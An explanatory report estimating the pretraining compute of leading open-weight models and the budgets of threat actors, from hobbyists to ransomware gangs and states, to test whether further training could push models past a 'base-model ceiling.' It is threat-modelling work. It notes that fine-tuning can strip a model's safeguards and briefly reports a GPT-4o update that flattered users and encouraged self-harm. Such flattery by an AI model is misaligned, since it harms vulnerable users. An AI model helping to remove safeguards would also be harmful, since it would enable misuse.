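# Threat-actor compute budgets and the pretraining cost of leading open-weight models

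## What a base-model ceiling is and how the compute ratio tests it

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and which its developer cannot recall. Text-generating examples include Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it further, for legitimate or criminal purposes. Some researchers suspect that the original training limits what further training can achieve, and that exceeding this limit would cost more than most malicious actors can spend. This supposed limit is called the base-model ceiling. Whether it matters in practice depends on how much computation the original training took, how much the various threat actors could buy, and what training on that scale has achieved so far.

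### How developers make a language model

A language model is a large network of numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the predictions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by a large international group of experts, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the first stage and usually the largest, the model learns to predict text from trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For leading systems, this takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and programming languages from its data but is awkward to use because it continues a user's text when the user wants an answer.

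All later training builds on the base model. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller, targeted set of examples, such as a collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to a score, which may come from human judgements or an automatic check of mathematics or code. Bengio and colleagues describe these later stages as requiring moderate compute and a lot of labour. Continued pretraining extends the original pretraining, usually with data from one field. "Added training" here means all the fine-tuning, RL and continued pretraining done once the weights are public.

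Publishing a model's weights changes who controls it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside evaluators found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, because nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Safeguards affect what a model will agree to do, whereas the ceiling limits what it is able to do, so a model without safeguards may still be no good at the task.

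### FLOP and GPU-hours

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. (The same letters sometimes stand for operations per second, which is a speed. Here they always count operations.) The European Commission (2025), the executive body of the European Union, gives two common ways of estimating the total in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. One starts from the hardware:

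C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the run achieves. If L is in hours, N × L gives the GPU-hours, the unit in which people rent compute. One of the annex's examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chip. At a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%, this comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. One H100-hour therefore provides roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

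The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with two in the forward pass through the network and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Such estimates are rough but accurate enough to compare a hobbyist with a state. The Commission accepts an error of 30% from developers who report their own figures.

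### The ceiling hypothesis and its rival

The argument for a ceiling is that cheap added training draws out abilities a model gained in pretraining. Casper and colleagues note from earlier research that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and an ability in one field usually depends on many others. A model that can work out why an engine is failing, for example, draws on physics, repair manuals and the way drivers describe odd noises. A few thousand fine-tuning examples cannot supply all that knowledge and can only steer the model towards abilities it already has. RL has a similar weakness, because a score can reinforce only those attempts that sometimes succeed. If the base model never gets near a correct answer, every attempt scores zero and the model has nothing to learn from. On this view, anyone who wants more ability must supply the missing breadth at something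 like the cost of pretraining.

This question matters to developers who want to publish weights safely, because one proposal is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. If the ceiling is real, the resulting gap in the model's knowledge should last, at least against people with small budgets; otherwise, filtering only delays attackers.

The rival view is that enough added training keeps adding capability. Its defenders can point out that added training adjusts the same weights by the same method as pretraining, and that nothing in the procedure prevents training from continuing after the developer stops. A malicious actor also doesn't need to add breadth, because the base model already has it. If a field makes up one part in a thousand of the pretraining text, an actor who trains on that field alone with 1% of the original compute shows the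 model ten times as much of it as the developer did. RL can go further, since the model produces its own practice material and can start on easier tasks where it sometimes succeeds. Leading developers also seem to be relying more on added training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra compute at the time of use.

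Believers in the ceiling argue that ten times as much text on a narrow subject may not exist, and that the developers in question had very strong base models and very large budgets for refining them. Sceptics argue that a model that seems to lack a skill usually has some of it. Both sides accept that an actor who could repeat all of pretraining could add whatever capability pretraining adds. They disagree about how much an actor could add with a much smaller budget, so the dispute needs a measure of how small that budget is relative to the cost of pretraining.

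### The compute ratio

The measure is the compute ratio, r:

r = compute spent on added training ÷ compute spent on pretraining the base model

The compute ratio r, which is the added training compute divided by the pretraining compute, is easy to confuse with s, the added training's share of the total. The two are related by s = r/(1 + r), or equivalently r = s/(1 − s). They are nearly equal when small, but the difference matters when they are large. For example, if later training took 75% of all the compute, then r = 0.75/0.25 = 3, so it used three times as much compute as pretraining.

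| Share of total compute, s | Compute ratio, r |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 75% | 300% |
| 90% | 900% |

For continued pretraining, r is the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones, because both runs use about six operations per parameter per token and the parameter count is the same. For the 3.8-billion-parameter model above, r = 1% means 33 billion tokens of new text and about 420 H100-hours. For a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain, it means about 56,000 H100-hours.

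RL fits this reading less well, since much of its compute goes on producing attempts, many of which are then discarded, but the discarded attempts still belong in the count. The European Commission treats privately generated training data for the largest models the same way, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps ten must count all 100. However, when a developer trains a second model on the outputs of a "teacher" model (distillation), the Commission leaves out the compute that trained the teacher. That exclusion is reasonable for book-keeping, but it exposes a weakness in any ratio of this kind. An actor who distils a stronger model may gain a lot at a very low r, because someone else's compute produced the capability. The ratio also excludes the extra compute that a user can spend when running the model, with no further training.

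This section divides r into three ranges. If the ceiling is real, an actor with r below 1% is limited to roughly the abilities of the model they downloaded. They can change its manner, remove its refusals and bring out knowledge it rarely shows, but they cannot add what the developer kept out of pretraining. They would gain more by waiting for a better base model than by training the current one further.

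When the compute ratio is between 1% and 100%, the ceiling is a matter of degree. The actor has enough compute to train the model on a lot of new material in one field, but not to match the breadth of the original run. If there were a real ceiling, gains in this range would come slowly, take more compute at each step and fail to spread beyond that field.

Above a compute ratio of 100%, the ceiling stops mattering much, however strong it is at lower ratios. An actor with that much compute could in principle get around a gap in someone else's model by pretraining a comparable one on data they choose, though they may lack the data or engineers to do so.

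These lines are conventions. The upper one has some logic, since it marks equality with the original run, but 1% is simply a round number. Neither is based on an observed abrupt change in how models learn, and measurements may well justify moving them. If added training at 0.5% gave a model an ability its base clearly lacked, the lower line would be in the wrong place and the ceiling hypothesis would be in doubt. If gains stopped at 30%, the ceiling would apply to far more actors than the lower line implies.

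### The European Union's one-third rule

The European Commission already uses a compute ratio as a threshold, though for a different purpose. The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, but it does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, give an "indicative criterion" under which the modifier becomes a provider if the changes use more than one third as much compute as training the original model did.

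If the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed number replaces it. That number is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model is in the Act's class of models "with systemic risk", and a third of 10²³ FLOP otherwise. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belong to the systemic-risk class.

The spring 2025 consultation draft set a much lower threshold, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's summary, *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, this is 0.03% of the original compute, or about ten weeks on a single H100. The final text raised the threshold for such a model about a thousandfold. The European Commission explains the relative threshold by the formula above, under which the same amount of new data requires more compute on a larger model,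 so a fixed threshold would treat large and small models unequally.

The rule is weak evidence about the ceiling. The Commission bases it on an "expectation" that so much training will change a model significantly, and cites no experiment. It also conceded that few modifications would meet the criterion at the time and called it primarily forward-looking. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines adds that they are not legally binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. For most modifiers who meet the criterion, the duties cover only the modification. If the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the modifier takes on the full duties for that class, including notifying the Commission.

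The Commission's ratio also differs slightly from r because its denominator is the original model's training compute, which includes fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining. If those later stages used compute equal to 20% of pretraining, the one-third threshold would correspond to r = 40%. With or without this adjustment, the threshold is well inside the middle range.

The rule appears to stand as the Commission wrote it in 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's account of the Digital Omnibus that amended the Act in July 2026, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems and several other changes, but no change to the one-third criterion. (It dates the guidelines to 2026, which conflicts with the Commission's own publication page.) Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission's new enforcement powers took effect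 on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The fallback figure for systemic-risk models could still change, because it depends on the 10²⁵ threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update that threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

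### Why the answer depends on the actor

The EU can apply one threshold to everybody because it is assigning documentation duties, but a ceiling affects actors differently depending on how much compute they have. Suppose, for illustration, that a model took 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain and its ceiling can be overcome at r = 5%. Reaching that point takes 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 280,000 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. The ceiling would constrain a hobbyist with one H100, who would need 32 years. It would not constrain a company with a thousand H100s, which would need twelve days, or a state with ten thousand, which would need a little over one day.

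Whether open-weight models have a ceiling therefore depends on the actor, and the question needs a separate answer for each actor tier. An actor tier is a class of threat actor defined by its resources. The tiers range from a lone individual through criminal and terrorist groups and well-funded firms to a leading state.

The ratio also depends on the choice of model. In a year, the hobbyist's single chip delivers about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is 0.16% of the large model's pretraining compute but 21% of the 3.8-billion-parameter model's. A weak actor can therefore reach the middle range by picking a small model, but would start from a much less capable base.

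## How much compute the leading open-weight models took to pretrain

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months later and took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. Most of the stronger models that followed it seem to have taken between 4 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. These figures are the denominators of the compute ratio, so an error in one carries over into every estimate of how far a given budget goes. Some are based on the developer's disclosures, but others are outside estimates that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

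### Counting operations and counting chip time

The formula 6 × parameters × tokens needs an adjustment for most recent models. It works as it stands for Llama 3.1 405B, which is dense. Most strong open-weight models since then are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into separate blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts to choose from in a layer and picks six for each token, plus one that every token uses, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a model profile from a chip research firm. The parameters that work on a given token are the active parameters, and the formula becomes:

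C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, uses this version in its methods page, *Estimation*. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, also uses it. Using DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead would overstate its compute by a factor of 18.

The formula leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. Nvidia's benchmarking notes for Llama 3.1 405B give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the formula gives. When applied to pretraining tokens, the formula also leaves out fine-tuning, RL and the experiments that came before the final training run. It also counts all operations equally, although chips can do low-precision arithmetic faster. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion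 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI doesn't correct for this in its database.

The other method multiplies GPU-hours by peak speed and utilisation. It includes all the computation the chips did, but it needs a utilisation figure, which developers often do not publish. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, but prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

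Anyone can check a model's parameter count in the downloaded files, but outsiders have to trust the developer's figures for training tokens and GPU-hours. Comparing the two methods is therefore one of the few ways they can check those figures.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reports 15.6 trillion training tokens and a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the formula:

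6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Meta's model card *Llama 3.1 8B*, which covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model. At 100% utilisation, these hours would provide 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Meta measured utilisation of 38–43% in different phases of the run, which gives 4.2–4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, up to a quarter more than the operation count.

Lost time probably explains much of the difference. The run used up to 16,384 chips working in sync, so one failed chip could stop the whole job. In one 54-day period, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions and traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Even so, the chips did useful work more than 90% of the time. Subtracting 10% for lost time lowers the hardware estimate to 3.8–4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding Nvidia's 9% for attention raises the operation count to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The model card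 does not break down its hours by training stage, so some of them may belong to fine-tuning. The remaining disagreement is well within the European Commission's 30% tolerance.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's own account, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in the arithmetic used in training. Pretraining took 2.664 million H800-hours, or just under eight weeks. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so the operation count implies a utilisation of 35%, which is within Epoch AI's typical range.

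The hardware method is less reliable for this model than for Llama because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The same run had a utilisation of only 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed 40% of that peak would get 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the operation count.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) acknowledges that some people have doubted DeepSeek's training figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a partial check. For a model of V3's size, its general training-cost formulas give 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, both within about 12% of the figures above. The reported hours are therefore plausible for the reported model. This does not confirm DeepSeek's token count, but a much larger run would have needed many more tokens than the company disclosed.

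| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Pretraining compute (operation count) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | 30.84 million (all training) | 2.664 million (pretraining only) |
| Implied utilisation of 16-bit peak | 35% | 35% |
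| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The last two rows show that DeepSeek got no more operations out of each chip-hour than Meta did. Its run was cheaper because the model needed fewer operations. The 8-bit arithmetic may only have offset the slower links and the extra traffic from sending tokens to different experts.

Both runs also performed about a third fewer FLOP per chip-hour than the 1.8 × 10¹⁸ in the Commission's example, which assumes 50% utilisation. Budget estimates that assume 50% therefore overstate how much compute a threat actor would get for its money.

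### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek's stated training cost has often served as evidence that strong models are now cheap to make. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* breaks it down as follows:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Fine-tuning and RL | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
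| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is what the run would have cost on rented chips, not what DeepSeek recorded spending. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* values its predicted 2.5 million hours at $2.9 million, or about $1.16 an hour, and this lower price explains most of the gap between its total and DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's assumption does not look unusual, however. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists $0.53 million for 258,048 H800-hours of RL on another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, which is also about $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B's hours would have cost about $62 million.

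DeepSeek says the figure leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments, which are trial runs that test one design choice at a time. Because the figure is only hours multiplied by a rental price, it also leaves out salaries and data, so the whole research effort behind a model costs more.

The 5,000 hours of fine-tuning and RL, a compute ratio of only 0.2%, are also misleading on their own. In this stage DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability from one of its R1 models, and the table doesn't include the compute used to train R1. V3's later training took so little compute partly because DeepSeek had already done compute-intensive work on another model.

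The $5.576 million is still a reasonable estimate of the compute cost for someone who already has the data, code and design and whose run succeeds the first time, but few threat actors are in that position.

### Models released since DeepSeek-V3

Developers rarely publish a compute total, so most figures for later models are estimates. Five of the estimates in the table below come from Epoch AI's database. The Llama figure is Meta's own, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from the formula.

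| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Llama 3.1 405B's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Formula | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "Likely" | 8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "Confident" | 8 |
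| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "Likely" | 9 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "Likely" | 9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI, "Likely" | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ | Formula | 4 |

"Confident" means that Epoch AI is 90% sure the true value lies within a factor of three of its estimate, and "Likely" means within a factor of ten. Taken literally, a compute ratio of 1% on Kimi K2.5 could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. The real uncertainty about compute may be smaller, because the label reflects whichever is least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 22 billion active parameters, and *ÜberWeb* lists 36 trillion training tokens for its smaller siblings. If the larger model was trained on the same amount, the formula gives 4.8 × 10²⁴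 FLOP, which matches Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI's totals can also exceed the pretraining compute that belongs in the ratio, because they include the compute used to train any earlier model the developer built on and do not always separate pretraining from other stages of training.

gpt-oss-120b shows how much this could matter. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for it, and getting 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP out of those hours would take an implausible 66% of the chips' 16-bit peak, or a plausible 33% of their 8-bit peak. However, the model has only about 5 billion active parameters. To use 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pretraining alone, OpenAI would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, more than four times Qwen3's 36 trillion. Either a lot of the compute went on RL, or the chips ran at a lower utilisation and the true total is smaller. With 36 trillion tokens, pretraining would have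 taken about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and any ratio calculated from Epoch AI's figure would be more than four times too low.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is easier to estimate. SemiAnalysis gives 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and "more than 32T" training tokens:

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (32 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.4 × 10²⁴

V4-Pro's pretraining compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, at 34 trillion tokens. The model is close to that threshold, but the published token count is too vague to show which side it is on. In August 2026, DeepSeek replaced this preview with a production version that it describes as much better at agentic work (carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools). The new version presumably had further training, but its pretraining compute should be about the same.

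### The newest models

As of October 2026, neither the developers nor independent researchers appear to have published a training compute figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Mistral Large 4 or Tencent's Hy4. Epoch AI's table also has no compute estimate for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, which came out between February and April 2026.

Partial disclosure is often not enough to estimate a model's pretraining compute. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 47 billion active parameters and 2,016 H800 chips for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, but it doesn't give the number of tokens or the length of the run, so neither method produces an estimate.

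When Epoch AI can't calculate a model's training compute more directly, it estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models with known compute, then finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This works best when the models get similar performance from the same amount of compute, but open-weight models of different generations don't. A curve fitted to models like Llama 3.1 405B would overestimate DeepSeek-V3's compute roughly tenfold.

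As a rough guess, a new model resembling V4-Pro, with 30–50 billion active parameters and 30–40 trillion training tokens, would take between 5.4 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. The newest models may not fit this description, and a developer with more chips could have used much more compute.

### Why Llama's run was so much larger

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were trained on almost the same amount of text. Llama took more compute almost entirely because it has eleven times as many active parameters.

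Meta chose that size using scaling laws, which are fitted relationships between a model's size, training data, compute and performance. It trained many small models, with at most 10²² FLOP each, and extrapolated to a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The result was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what Meta built. But this was the best size for a dense model trained on Meta's data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose a dense design over a mixture-of-experts one to make training as stable as possible. DeepSeek chose mixture-of-experts for V3 after trying it in its previous model, V2, and reported no unrecoverable failures during V3's training.

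*Rethinking LLM Advancement* credits V3's efficiency to mixture-of-experts, low-precision arithmetic and a compressed form of attention. Mixture-of-experts explains most of the reduction in FLOP. Low-precision arithmetic makes each operation faster but doesn't reduce the number of operations, and DeepSeek presents compressed attention mainly as a way to make the finished model run more efficiently.

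V3 took less than a tenth of the compute that Llama did, and its reported scores are modestly higher. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek reports 59.1 for V3 and Meta reports 51.1 for Llama. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the scores are 75.9 and 73.3. Each company tested its own model. The scores are for the finished models and include the effect of V3's distillation from R1, so they are only indirect evidence about the base models. DeepSeek also claimed that V3's base model was the strongest open one at the time, especially in code and mathematics, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* describes the finished Llama as "comparable or worse".

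Pretraining compute is a poor guide to how good a base model is, at least when the models come from different years or have different designs. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain. Kimi K2.5, a later model, scores 148 and took an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The same budget on different models

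The table below shows each model's compute ratio for a budget of 10²³ FLOP, or about 80,000 H100-hours at the efficiency Meta and DeepSeek achieved. The last column shows how much new text the budget would cover in continued pretraining.

| Model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Compute ratio for 10²³ FLOP | New tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.26% | 41 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1% | 340 billion |
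| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0% | 450 billion |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.8% | 2.1 trillion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 14% | 2.1 trillion |

This actor falls below the 1% line on Llama 3.1 405B but well inside the middle range on DeepSeek-V3. The difference matters in practice, because the same money lets them train V3 on eleven times as much text. However, the ratio doesn't account for V3's memory requirement, since all 671 billion parameters have to be in the chips' memory during training even though each token uses only a small share of them. The actor therefore needs a large cluster even for a short run.

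The table also shows that choosing a small model can give a weak actor only a limited advantage. Qwen3-8B has about a fifth as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so it took about half as much compute. An actor who switches from V3 to Qwen3-8B only roughly doubles their compute ratio. Llama 3.1 8B gives a higher ratio than Qwen3-8B because Meta trained it on less than half as much text.

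A malicious actor can pick whichever open-weight model best suits their purpose. Llama 3.1 405B is now an unlikely choice because it needs more compute for further training than the newer models do and is no better to begin with. Comparing an actor's compute budget with that model's pretraining compute therefore makes added training look weaker than it would be in practice. For large models, the most relevant comparisons are with DeepSeek-V3 and its successors, which took between about 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to pretrain.

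## What hobbyists, criminals, terrorist groups, firms and states can spend

There is little public evidence of what malicious actors have spent on training AI models, so estimates of their budgets have to start from what they have spent on other operations or what they earn. Neither amount is the same as what they could spend on compute. A terrorist plot may be cheap only because the plotters chose a cheap method, and a gang that collects $50 million in ransoms has to pay its members and money launderers before it can rent chips.

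### Two published scales

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, divides hacking operations into five "operational capacities" according to the people, time, money and infrastructure behind them. RAND made the scale to help AI companies protect unreleased weights from theft. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints and uses the same definitions.

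*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes a different scale for developers of open-weight models. It rates an actor on six separate attributes, including skill, organisation, time and financial capacity. Financial capacity has five tiers in 2026 dollars.

| Level | RAND: an operation comparable to | RAND: budget | Zhang: tier | Zhang: example |
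|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Minimal: under $1,000 | Stabbing of a British MP in 2010, at most about $75 |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Low: $1,000 to $50,000 | Attempted airliner bombing in 2009 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Moderate: $50,000 to $1 million | September 11 attacks, about $900,000 |
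| 4 | 100 people from various professions, for a year | Up to $10 million | High: $1 million to $10 million | Conti's ransomware campaigns |
| 5 | 1,000 people years ahead of published research, for years | Up to $1 billion | Substantial: over $10 million | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme, about $69 million |

RAND's and Zhang's scales share boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million. This agreement is weak evidence for those boundaries, because Zhang drew on RAND's report when choosing what to measure. The scales differ most at the top, where RAND's stops at $1 billion and Zhang's has no upper limit. Zhang's highest tier therefore includes both the US government and a religious sect that spent $69 million.

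RAND's budgets are judgements. Its researchers developed the categories in consultation with experts and describe them as thresholds along a continuum. Each budget covers only "the specific operation", so it excludes any infrastructure the attackers already have. RAND also points out that a state with existing capabilities pays much less for one more attack than it would to develop those capabilities from nothing. Similarly, a state that already owns a large cluster pays mainly for electricity and staff when it trains a model, so RAND's figures probably understate what it could do.

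The figures may be too high for actors without their own chips. RAND's third level has ten professionals and its fourth has 100 people, and both budgets work out at $100,000 per person. The definitions do not specify whether the budgets include wages. If they do, wages could use up most of the money.

Zhang's boundaries have more evidence behind them, at least for the lower tiers. He looked for natural groupings in what threat actors had spent, then checked them against the prices of AI compute, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. By his figures, an actor in the Moderate tier could buy a small cluster for fine-tuning. $1 million buys at most 25 H100s at about $40,000 each. Zhang warns that data are sparse for the upper tiers, partly because expensive operations are rare and partly because outsiders struggle to reconstruct their financing. He calls the Substantial tier a preliminary attempt.

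AI developers have added little to this evidence. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and quoted every description of a threat actor. Most use phrases such as "well-resourced" without a figure. The exception is Magic, a US start-up. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million in compute attacking critical infrastructure. OpenAI's researchers also assumed a seven-figure budget when they tested gpt-oss. Both budgets are assumed rather than observed. Magic's example supports Zhang's decision to rate skill and money separately, because few talented undergraduates have $1 million.

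### Hobbyists and their communities

RAND's two lowest budget levels, $1,000 and $10,000, fit most people who train models in their spare time. A very keen hobbyist could spend more, as people do on cars and boats, but most could not afford $40,000 for a single H100. Renting is easier to afford. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate, $10,000 pays for 5,000 chip-hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for 26 days.

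Communities can raise more by pooling money. If 1,000 members of an online forum each give $50, they have $50,000, the top of Zhang's Low tier. Public fundraising is easiest for projects that most people find tolerable. A group that openly collects money to train a model for attacks would attract the police, and the payment company could close its account.

Pooling computers to train a model is harder than pooling money. Volunteers have long lent their home computers to scientific projects such as Folding@home, but those projects split their work into pieces that each computer can finish alone. Chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and home internet connections are far slower than the links inside a data centre. Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic and have trained language models over the internet, but a large mixture-of-experts model still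 needs too much memory to suit home computers. A thousand gaming computers therefore provide much less usable computing power for training than their chips' combined peak speed.

A hobbyist can also use compute without paying for it. Zhang has a separate scale for the infrastructure an actor can already use, and its second level, "Privileged", includes access to compute through a university or employer. A graduate student with an account on a university cluster could use more chip-hours than they could afford to buy, though an administrator might notice and stop them. Once a hobbyist publishes a fine-tuned model, others can build on it for free, so a community's best model may reflect the budget of its richest contributor.

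### Criminal groups

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. Their income is easier to estimate than most criminals' income because cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, and banks have to report suspicious ones.

FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counted $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, across 4,194 incidents. Payments peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023. They fell by a third to $734 million in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026), which suggests that American and British police action against two groups may have contributed. These totals include only payments that financial institutions reported, so the true figures are presumably higher.

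Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates that ransomware payments totaled $820 million in 2025. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that this is 8% below the company's estimate for 2024, but revisions may erase the fall. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects that the 2025 total could eventually exceed $900 million.

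This income is spread across a whole criminal industry. A leading gang that collected a tenth of the 2025 total would receive $82 million. Many gangs supply their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and usually keep most of each ransom. If the gang kept a quarter, it would have about $20 million. It would have to pay programmers, negotiators and money launderers from this, and its leaders would expect large profits. If it put a quarter of that $20 million into training a model, it would spend about $5 million. These shares are assumptions, but only quite extreme ones would give a figure far above $10 million. Zhang places Conti, a large Russian-speaking gang, in the $1 million to $10 million tier, which suggests a similar scale.

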